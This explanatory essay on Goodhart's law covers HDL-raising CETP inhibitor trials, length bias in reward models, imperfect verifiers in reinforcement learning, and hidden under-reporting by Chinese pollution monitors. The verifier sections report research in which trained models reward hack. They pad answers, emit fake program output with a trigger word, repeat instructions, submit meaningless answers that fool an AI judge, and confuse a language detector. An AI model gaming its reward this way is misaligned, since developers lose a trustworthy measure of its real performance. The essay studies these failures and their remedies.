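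They argue that a single overall score could not avoid this problem because one number can control only one dimension of quality. This part of their argument is weaker, because the true goal in their own model is also a single number. A score can depend on every attribute without listing them separately, but its designer still has to make it respond to each in roughly the right proportion.

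## Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol: divergence after an intervention

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. HDL (high-density lipoprotein) particles pick up cholesterol from artery walls, while LDL (low-density lipoprotein) particles can deposit it there. According to *CANHEART*, an article on HDL as a risk factor, observational studies found 38 per cent lower odds of a heart attack for each additional standard deviation of HDL cholesterol. The link also holds for patients who take statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL. Several drug companies therefore treated HDL cholesterol as a proxy for protection against heart disease and looked for ways to raise it.

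### Four drugs with the same target

Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking it raises HDL cholesterol and usually lowers LDL cholesterol. The review *Unravelling HDL* describes four such drugs, each from a different company.

Pfizer's torcetrapib came first. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All took a statin, and a random half also took torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that the drug raised average HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and LDL cholesterol fell by 25 per cent. But the investigators stopped the trial early, in December 2006, because more patients on the drug were dying. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event in two groups, was 1.25 for major cardiovascular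 events and 1.58 for death. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, over a median of 550 days.

Roche's dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by only 30 per cent and did not change LDL. It did not reduce cardiovascular events in patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency.

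Neither result settled the matter, because torcetrapib had toxic side effects and dalcetrapib was weak. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of Eli Lilly's evacetrapib, which seemed to have neither fault. The researchers gave 12,092 patients either evacetrapib or a placebo. Within three months, evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 133 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 31 per cent. But 12.9 per cent of patients on evacetrapib had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8 per cent on placebo (hazard ratio 1.01, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.11).

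Evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about five times its standard deviation among the trial's patients. If each increase of one standard deviation caused a 38 per cent reduction in the odds of a heart attack, an increase of five would reduce the odds by about 91 per cent. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but Lincoff and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a reduction of only 13.5 per cent, and they did not find a reduction that large.

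Merck's anacetrapib did help a little. *REVEAL* (Landray and Bowman, 2017) tested it in 30,449 patients with atherosclerotic vascular disease. Over a median of 4.1 years, 10.8 per cent of those on anacetrapib had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8 per cent on placebo. Merck did not seek approval for the drug.

| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
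| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | +30% | No change | No reduction |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | No reduction |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −17% | 9% fewer |

*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes anacetrapib's benefit to a fall in apolipoprotein B, a protein on the surface of LDL and similar particles, rather than to the rise in HDL. A rough calculation supports this. The cardiovascular researcher Kausik Ray gives a rule of thumb in an interview (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*) that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL reduces risk by 22 per cent. The anacetrapib patients started with an average LDL of 61 mg/dL, so a 17 per cent fall is about 10 mg/dL, which should prevent about 6 per cent of events. The trial found a 9 per cent reduction, which leaves only about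 3 percentage points that the doubling of HDL could explain.

The same rule fails for evacetrapib, for which it predicts a reduction of about 17 per cent. Lincoff and colleagues would have expected about 15. One possible reason is that evacetrapib reduced apolipoprotein B by only about 20 per cent, so it may have removed cholesterol from LDL particles more than it removed the particles. Chance may also have hidden a small benefit, since the confidence interval just reaches the 9 per cent reduction seen with anacetrapib.

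### Why a better blood test would not have helped

Lincoff and colleagues had one central laboratory measure the patients' cholesterol. The change in HDL cholesterol differed between the two groups by 131.6 percentage points (confidence interval 130.0 to 133.1). The measurements were accurate, and HDL cholesterol really had risen.

A small model shows why more precision would not have helped. Let U be a person's metabolic health, which raises HDL and also protects the heart, and suppose that HDL itself has no effect on the heart. Then

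M = U + other influences on HDL + reading error

G = U + other influences on the heart.

All the terms are independent, and U and the other influences on HDL each have a variance of 1. If nobody intervenes, each extra unit of M predicts an extra 1/(2 + variance of the reading error) units of G. This is the same kind of fraction as in the ranking of schools by test scores. But a drug that acts only on the other influences on HDL raises M without changing G.

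| Variance of reading error | Gain in G that the correlation predicts per unit of M | Gain in G from the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Better measurement widens the gap between the predicted and actual health gains from the drug. Random error in the blood test weakens the correlation between HDL and health, so removing it raises the predicted gain without changing the drug's effect. A stronger drug also widens the gap. With a perfect blood test, raising measured HDL (M) by 2 units predicts a gain of 1 in health (G), and raising it by 4 predicts a gain of 2, but G does not change in either case.

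A life insurer could still lower its costs by choosing customers with high HDL, just as the basketball club gains by recruiting tall players. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone who only selects can be wrong about causes without suffering causal Goodhart, although the mistake may worsen regressional or extremal Goodhart. For example, if the insurer already knew each applicant's metabolic health, HDL would add no information in this model, because M and G are unrelated among people with the same U.

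### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three forms according to what the intervention changes.

A campaign that gets people to exercise and lose weight acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, so HDL rises and heart disease falls. But if it brings everyone to the same high level of metabolic health, the remaining differences in HDL no longer indicate who is at risk. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that further selection or intervention on the metric can then be counterproductive.

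An intervention on an *intermediary* changes something on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. The proxy may then improve without any change in the goal, so it no longer reflects the goal's state. CETP is close to such an intermediary. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, suggest that high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, increase CETP activity, which lowers HDL cholesterol. High triglycerides are common in people with poor metabolic health. If so, low HDL is partly a sign of poor metabolic health, and a CETP inhibitor removes that sign by raising HDL. The match is imperfect because this path starts from a cause of heart disease rather than from heart disease itself.

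In *metric manipulation*, someone changes the proxy directly, as when a laboratory clerk adds 40 to every HDL result. A more secure test would help prevent this, but it would not have helped with evacetrapib, because a second laboratory would have confirmed the high readings.

### Missing benefit and added harm

A missing causal link can explain why evacetrapib did not help, but not why more patients died on torcetrapib. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and lowered potassium. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, an article on the failure of these drugs, notes that torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in rats, which lack CETP, so the drug must also act on something else. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of drug development, attributes the deaths to such off-target effects.

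The evidence is mixed. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure rose less. But a later analysis found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients with larger falls in potassium or larger rises in bicarbonate, as one would expect if aldosterone were responsible. Both findings compare patients who reacted differently to the same drug. Those patients may have differed in other ways, so the comparisons have the same weakness as the original link between HDL and heart disease. The investigators did not settle on a mechanism.

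*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that off-target effects are unlikely to explain the whole result, because they would have had to cancel a 25 per cent benefit from lower LDL and a 75 per cent benefit from higher HDL, and then add 25 per cent more harm. But the 75 per cent benefit is expected only if HDL protects the heart. If it doesn't, side effects would have had to raise the rate of cardiovascular events by about two-thirds to turn a 25 per cent reduction into a 25 per cent increase. That is still a large effect, but far smaller than the article's total of 125 per cent. The argument is better evidence against a large benefit from HDL than against harmful side effects.

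The two failures need different remedies. Measuring only HDL cholesterol can miss a drug's side effects, such as changes in blood pressure or aldosterone. Measuring more of these gives developers a better chance of noticing the harm, but it does not make raising HDL protect the heart.

### What the genetic evidence added

Researchers can study the effect of HDL without giving anyone a drug by using a method called *Mendelian randomization*. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises HDL resembles a small, lifelong randomized trial.

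*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) examined a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers have high HDL cholesterol, and observational data predicted that their odds of a heart attack would be 13 per cent lower. Their actual odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. A score that combined several HDL-raising variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation, compared with 0.62 in observational studies. For LDL, by contrast, the genetic estimate was 2.13 and the observational one 1.54, so both linked higher LDL to higher odds of a heart attack.

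The HDL results were weaker evidence than they first appeared. The interval for the combined score, 0.68 to 1.26, excludes the observational estimate but is compatible with a sizeable benefit. Thomas and colleagues later examined the endothelial lipase variant in 122,733 patients with coronary artery disease, about six times as many as before, and 424,528 people without it. The odds ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.95. More data helped because the earlier estimate contained random error.

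Other ways of raising HDL had the opposite effect. Per standard deviation of extra HDL cholesterol, Thomas and colleagues estimated these odds ratios for coronary artery disease:

| Gene through which HDL rises | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| LIPG (endothelial lipase variant) | 0.64 |
| LCAT | 1.28 |
| LIPC | 1.28 |

So raising HDL has no single effect. Thomas and colleagues suggest that HDL cholesterol is a proxy for how well the body removes cholesterol from artery walls. Variants in the genes LCAT and LIPC appear to load HDL particles with more cholesterol without improving this removal. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence on evacetrapib doesn't fit it easily. In an earlier trial, the drug had increased the blood's capacity to draw cholesterol out of cells, a laboratory measure closer to the supposed mechanism than HDL cholesterol is, yet it prevented no cardiovascular events.

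Genetic evidence also depends on the variant affecting the disease only through the trait under study. Thomas and colleagues found that 47 per cent of HDL variants also affected triglycerides, and that 31 per cent affected body mass index, diabetes or blood pressure. They adjusted for these traits, but a variant may also act through something nobody has measured.

### What a trial costs and how far its result carries

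A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates are attractive because they give results sooner. Lincoff and colleagues could see the effect on HDL after three months, but they did not learn that evacetrapib was not preventing cardiovascular events until three years after the first patient enrolled.

Outcome trials also need to be large because events are rare. When events split about evenly between two groups, the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio has a standard error of roughly 2/√(number of events). The evacetrapib trial had 1,555 events, so its standard error was about 0.05 and its confidence interval extended about 10 per cent either side of the estimate. Halving that margin would take four times as many events. A trial needs about 3,500 events to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent reduction. The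 anacetrapib trial had about 3,400. The evacetrapib trial would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

A randomized trial measures the drug's effect because chance decides who gets the drug, so metabolic health and every other shared cause should be about equal in the two groups. But the result applies to that drug, at that dose, in patients like those in the trial. For example, torcetrapib and anacetrapib block the same protein, but they had opposite effects on cardiovascular risk in their trials.

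Strong genetic evidence does not guarantee that a drug will work either. Genetic studies have long indicated that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes heart disease. In November 2026, Campbell reported the first outcome trial of a drug that targets it, pelacarsen. The drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in 8,323 patients who had high lipoprotein(a) and established cardiovascular disease. Ray still thinks lipoprotein(a) is a cause, and suggests that the treatment may need to last longer or may help only patients whose other risks are uncontrolled. A gene acts from conception, whereas these patients started the drug after they were ill.

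Regulators still accept surrogates, and in July 2026 they approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL by more than half, without outcome data. Ray defends relying on LDL here because drugs that lower it in five different ways have reduced cardiovascular events, and enlicitide blocks the same interaction as existing antibody drugs. This argument is much better than one based on correlation, because it rests on several interventions.

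The same argument is weaker for obicetrapib, a newer CETP inhibitor, given evacetrapib's results. The European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol in September 2026 but requires the final results of an outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib* (2026).

### Reward models that favour long answers

In language model training, answer length can be a misleading target in the same way as HDL cholesterol. People with more to say usually write more, so useful content is a shared cause of length and quality. A reward model that learns from people's choices may learn to associate length with quality. Training can then push the language model to add words without adding content, which raises its reward without improving its answers.

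Greater accuracy on the same kind of data may not prevent this, just as a better blood test would not have made evacetrapib work. Part of the error also comes from the data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that human raters disproportionately favour longer answers. Length causes these raters to give higher ratings, although it does not cause higher quality. A reward model that perfectly captured the causes of their ratings would still reward padding, so developers have to decide that length should not count.

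*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* finds that length bias does not grow linearly with answer length, so subtracting a fixed penalty for every word does not fully correct it. In an invented example, padding an answer from 100 to 300 words raises its reward by 1.0, and padding it from 300 to 500 words raises it by only 0.2. A penalty of 0.3 per 100 words leaves a net gain of 0.4 for the first 200 extra words and a net loss of 0.4 for the next 200. The language model would still learn to pad its answers, up to about 300 words. The paper's method therefore trains an ordinary reward model, fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, and uses that curve to correct the scores.

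*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead changes the reward model's training by adding a term, called causal regularization, that discourages the scores from depending on length. The reward models were then used to train language models across a range of settings, which is a more demanding test than accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. Both versions of the method performed better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

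*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into features that should affect the reward and features that should not. For answers to math problems, the predicted reward depended much less on length than with strong existing methods. The method also made rewards less sensitive to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user instead of giving a truthful answer.

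Making a reward model less sensitive to length does not necessarily improve answers. A proof that omits a necessary step is shorter and worse, so a reward model that ignored everything connected with length would lose useful information. A plot of reward against length across existing answers is also observational, since the longer answers may differ in content too.

Direct experiments are far cheaper with reward models than in medicine. A developer can add empty sentences to a random half of a set of answers, then compare how the reward model and careful human judges score the two halves. If the padding raises the reward but not the judges' scores, the developer has measured the effect of that intervention. The developer would still learn little about other kinds of padding, such as repeated caveats or invented examples, which would need separate tests.

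## Answer checkers with similar error rates and different training results

Some questions have answers that a program can check, so developers can train a language model on them without a reward model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the language model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Training then makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier can be a program that compares a number with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or another language model. The goal G is the share of answers that are correct, and the proxy M is the share that the verifier accepts.

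A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. For example, a verifier that compares answers character by character gives a false negative if a model writes 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between random and systematic errors to verifiers. A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the answer's format or a particular word. Only the rates of systematic errors can change during training, as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

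### How random errors slow training

Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 20 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, and both kinds of error are random. Correct answers then get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, a difference of 0.6. With a perfect verifier the difference would be 1. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

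which statisticians call Youden's index. The proxy is on average M = false-positive rate + J × G, or 0.2 + 0.6G in this example. As long as J is positive, M and G rise together. M overstates G at first (0.32 when G is 0.2) and understates it later (0.74 when G is 0.9).

The false-positive rate cancels out during training because the usual algorithms compare each answer with a group of answers to the same question. GRPO, a common one, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get the answer's *advantage*. If half the answers in a group are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 with a perfect verifier and 0.3 on average with this one, so the signal is 0.6 times as strong.

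GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can weaken the signal further. When one answer in ten is correct, these random errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to about 0.44, and the signal falls to about 41% of its strength without errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how J affects a whole training run. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the checker's errors only slow this down, roughly doubling the number of steps at J = 0.5. At J = 0 the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems for a fixed number of steps. It solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training.

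| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The standard deviation of the reward may explain why the two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results. When 13 per cent of answers are correct, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers is about 1.5 standard deviations if the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct answers, but about 0.7 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. The first verifier's rewards are more informative because they are rare and go only to correct answers, while the second rewards many answers, most of them wrong. The order reverses when the model is nearly always right, so false negatives are not always less harmful than false positives.

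The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would eventually catch up. With a KL penalty, they would not catch up even in theory, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward signal. A weaker signal therefore leaves the model closer to where it started, however long training lasts.

### Where tolerance of random errors ends

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40 per cent of questions, so that every correct answer to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. The model's score on a standard maths test still rose from about 5 per cent to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when no rewards were reversed. Training failed when rewards were reversed for 50 per cent of questions.

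Both figures fit the theory. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the direction of the update, so if this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At 40 per cent, the average update is 0.2 times the clean one and still in the right direction, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a model that is weaker at mathematics, fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30 per cent of questions. The theory does not explain this, since J was 0.4 and the model should only have learned more slowly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar contrast. Models that were already good at a kind of task could cope with wrong rewards, while weaker models gained nothing from them.

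The Qwen result may therefore reflect what the model had learned before this training. When Lv and colleagues rewarded it for using stock phrases of careful reasoning and never checked the answers, its score reached 70.2 per cent before declining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen models fail to transfer to other model families. One reason may be that the test was in the Qwen models' training data. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that a related Qwen model, given the first 60 per cent of each problem, could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems in this test, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

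How well training tolerates checker errors also depends on how the errors are spread. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. Reversing the rewards of whole groups of answers lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point at rates up to 20 per cent and by about 2 points at 30 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20 per cent could be nearly 3 points. At 40 per cent, the score dropped clearly. Reversing the rewards of individual answers lowered the score more. At a rate of 10 per cent, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 with no errors.

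The reason may be that individual errors spoil more comparisons between answers. If each of eight answers to a question has a 10 per cent chance of error, 57 per cent of groups contain at least one error, whereas reversing whole groups at the same rate affects only 10 per cent of them. Lv and colleagues had expected individual errors to do little lasting damage. That view could still be compatible with the results of Plesner and colleagues, who trained for a limited time and made only one or two runs for most of these comparisons.

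Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim that models learn well from wrong answer keys. They found that training data described as all wrong in earlier work contained some correct answers. Models trained on truly wrong keys did 8 to 10 per cent worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data, and those trained on data with human annotators' real mistakes did 5 to 12 per cent worse at writing database queries.

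Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the tolerance results by pointing to the kind of error. The wrong keys came from a model's mistakes, so they reward the wrong answers a model is likely to give. These errors are systematic, but each applies to only one question, so the model cannot use it to earn rewards on others. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent, and training did not collapse.

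### One task, with errors added on purpose

Egashira and colleagues wanted errors that a model could exploit everywhere. They needed a task with a perfect verifier so they could add errors to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 from *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a library of generated reasoning tasks.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions, 256 in total. The table shows the models' accuracy after training, measured on 500 fresh questions. Before training, they got about 21 and 16 per cent right, respectively.

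| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
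| Accepted any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, in which accuracy lags behind a clean run but ends up close to it. But when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model had not caught up after 500 steps.

Accepting near misses caused accuracy to plateau well above its starting level, so this is a shortfall. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 steps. If every answer in a group gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the model can't learn from that group. The polite opening word had a similar effect.

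The programming word did harm by causing a collapse. The model wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, and gave that as its answer instead of inserting the word into a normal solution. The verifier accepted these answers, so training reinforced the habit and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained for only 250 steps. But the evidence comes from one simple task with errors the researchers chose.

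### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

Both trigger words made the verifier accept any answer, so the difference comes from what else the model does when it uses them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*. They compute each answer's advantage from the perfect verifier's rewards, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger word.

Suppose two of four answers are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If the trigger appears only in one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than the others.

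To test whether this predicts the outcome, they made 51 more runs with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
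| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

In the top two rows, the verifiers wrongly accepted similar shares of answers at the start, but one model finished at 68 per cent and the other at 2. The phrase in the first row appears in ordinary working, when the model adds a number to a running total. The phrase in the second row comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering.

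The phrase's frequency also affected the result. A less common phrase with a negative conditional advantage disappeared from the model's answers, because the model got its rewards from correct answers, which seldom contained the phrase. If the conditional advantage was positive, a less common phrase appeared more often as correct answers did, and accuracy then levelled off.

The harm a verifier's errors do can depend on the model being trained. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned model, it never wrote the programming word during training, and its accuracy rose as it would have with a perfect verifier. But accepting near misses, which had only made the other models plateau, made this one collapse at most tolerances. It could already get close to the right answer, so the reward did little to push it toward exact answers.

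Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern on tasks without a single right answer. They had an AI judge score health advice and instruction following against a list of criteria, and biased the scores with a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Models began to exploit six of the eight biases, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature was more closely correlated with good answers early in training. The last of the six to be exploited was correlated with worse answers. A bias that looks harmless after 300 steps may therefore still matter after 500.

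### A verifier with fewer errors and a worse result

Making the verifier stricter about near misses helped very little. When Egashira and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 100 to 10 per cent of the true value, Qwen's final accuracy rose from 66.9 to 69.2 per cent and OLMo's from 50.8 to 54.3 per cent.

They also halved the tolerated range by accepting near misses on only one side of the true value. The new verifier accepted every correct answer and made only mistakes that the old one also made. Its initial false-positive rate was lower and its J was higher, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

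For example, suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's estimates are normally distributed around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 3. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 succeeds nearly every time, so training doesn't push the model to aim elsewhere. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 succeeds half the time and aiming at 105 succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The second verifier accepts only half the range of wrong answers that the first does, but they are all too high, so training teaches the model to overestimate.

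### Why false negatives did less damage

In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so the false-negative rate began close to 100 per cent. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the program that detected the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A model that gets around a false negative must still answer correctly to be rewarded, unlike one that exploits a false positive. False negatives do more damage when the model cannot get around them. For example, it cannot learn a topic from a verifier that rejects every answer on that topic.

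A false positive must also be reliable to be worth exploiting. When the programming word worked only 80 per cent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the models ignored the word, and accuracy was close to that of a clean run. The 50 per cent verifier also made fewer errors, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reliability from that of the error rate. It does suggest that checking an answer twice with an inconsistent verifier could backfire if one acceptance is enough, because two independent checks at 50 per cent would accept an answer containing the word 75 per cent of the time.

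Using the perfect verifier for some training steps also helped. Using it for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to give correct answers along with it. The flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100 per cent, although by then the models were doing the task.

### A more accurate verifier that models learned to fool

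In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics verifiers. When rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99 per cent of the time, but on average they accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers. They missed more correct answers from stronger models, which often answered hard questions correctly in forms that the rules did not cover.

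Huang and colleagues therefore passed every answer that the rules rejected to a small language model for a second opinion. This raised the best average score across several maths tests from 55.0 with the rules alone to 57.3.

They then trained the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49, and 73 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68. But the best score after reinforcement learning with this verifier was only 55.6. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while true accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and training collapsed. On another set of maths problems, the improved verifier reduced the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

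Not all verifiers based on language models have this weakness. Huang and colleagues tried to fool many of them with misleading answers. Two specially trained verifiers had the same precision on the fixed set, where 90 per cent of the answers each accepted were correct. The first recognised 86 per cent of the correct answers and the second 78 per cent, but a misleading preface fooled the first 22 per cent of the time and the second 0.2 per cent. The second gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, which may leave less for a misleading answer to influence. When Huang and colleagues used it for training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

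The small model had been easy to fool even before its extra training, but the model under training had not exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect their model was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a verifier that is safe with today's model could fail with a stronger one.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, and the error rate determines how severe it is. For random errors, the average rate is a fair summary. Reducing both error rates from 20 to 10 per cent raises J from 0.6 to 0.8, and training needs about a quarter fewer steps. For a false positive that the model can learn to trigger, the initial rate may be a poor guide, because training can raise it to nearly 100 per cent.

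A rare flaw is also easy to miss in a test. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, a test with 1,000 wrong answers will reveal one mistake on average. A training run as long as Egashira and colleagues' produces 128,000 answers, so the model has many more chances to come across the flaw than the tester had. Whether it does can depend on luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with an AI judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed.

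Average accuracy still helps predict training results. In one comparison in the synthesis, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. But a different verifier, far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, improved training by only 0.8 points. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

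The synthesis recommends measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. A developer can then notice a rising false-positive rate and repair the verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for inputs that fooled an AI judge and retrained the judge on them. This reduced the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems. A new search then found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

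## Automatic air-pollution monitors in China: divergence caused by people judged on the number

Chinese city leaders win promotion partly by meeting central government targets, including those for air quality. For years their cities also collected the pollution readings that the government used to judge them. Between 2012 and 2014 the government automated the monitoring stations, and reported pollution jumped. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding.

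This is an example of adversarial Goodhart. The goal G is clean air throughout a city, and the proxy M is the air quality that the monitors report. An official can raise M by cutting pollution or by tampering with the readings. AI agents graded by tests face the same kind of choice.

### A jump in the readings but not in the air

Before automation, local environmental bureaus sent in their figures and nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Under the new system, readings go to the central government in real time, and a station triggers an alert if its readings differ from those of nearby stations. The stations kept their old instruments and methods for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), so the new system mainly made the data harder to tamper with, rather than more precise.

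Greenstone and colleagues studied 123 cities, with 654 stations, that had published readings both before and after the switch. Each city automated all its stations on a single day. There is no reason to expect actual pollution to jump that day, so a sudden rise in reported levels suggests that the earlier figures were too low. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Reported levels rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), or 35 per cent of the average after automation. They were still well above the old levels a year later.

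Independent satellite measurements of how much sunlight the particles in the air block showed no step at the switch. The monitors that the United States ran at its consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant step either. The step was even larger, at 57 µg/m³, in the 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline. These cities probably did not choose their date to hide past under-reporting, as others might have done by switching in a season when the air was getting cleaner. Greenstone and colleagues also found that the new system's requirement for more hours of data in each daily average could not account for the step.

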